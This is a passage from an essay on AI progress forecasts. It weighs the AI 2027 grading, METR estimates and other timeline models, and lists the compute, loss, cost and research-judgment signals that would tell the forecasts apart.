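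*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure later revised to about 75%. Leaving aside the effects of automated research, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in compute and staff to hold progress back further. By August, the group had a detailed model of its own, and even the most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold acceleration by November. If METR's estimate is correct, the forecasters had overestimated the pace of progress in 2025 and underestimated it a year later. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt, whose expectations moved the same way, expected AI to speed up research only 1.15- to 1.3-fold in 2026.

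These swings occur partly because converting inputs to capability is the weakest step in the forecast. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, explain that nobody knows what time horizon AI would need to replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now prefer to estimate how much AI speeds up programmers and project that forward with effective compute. This is closer to what they care about, but it relies on people's judgments of their own productivity.

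### Observations that would tell the forecasts apart

Most of these forecasts agree about 2026, so the next two years should be more informative. The most useful things to watch are:

- **Progress after compute slows.** If a company's compute growth falls to twofold a year and its models gain about 8 index points a year, Whitfill and colleagues are right about the link between compute and methods. Gains of 14 points or more would mean that something else, probably automated research, had made up the difference.
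- **Loss at a given amount of compute.** OpenAI has published how well its models predict text after pre-training, shown how this improved over time, and asked other companies to do the same. With the training compute for each model, these figures would show whether methods are improving faster than before, without relying on benchmarks that run out of hard tasks.
- **The cost of each completed task.** Ord's explanation predicts that longer horizons will increasingly come from more expensive answers. If horizons grow while the cost of a task of fixed length falls quickly, his slowdown is less likely.
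- **Judgment.** Fully automated research requires models to choose good questions and recognise bad results. If METR's staff still reject every test that AI systems design at the end of 2027, the AI Futures Project's forecast will almost certainly have failed.
- **The largest orders for computers.** A developer that finances a training system costing several hundred billion dollars will have passed the point where Nesov expected spending to stop rising.

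A deliberate slowdown would make the pace of progress harder to interpret. In 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called for the leading companies to slow down together, and several of them supported the idea. If they do, slower progress in 2027 won't show that the inputs had run short. A missed date also won't count against the AI Futures Project's forecast, which assumes no substantial slowdown of this kind.
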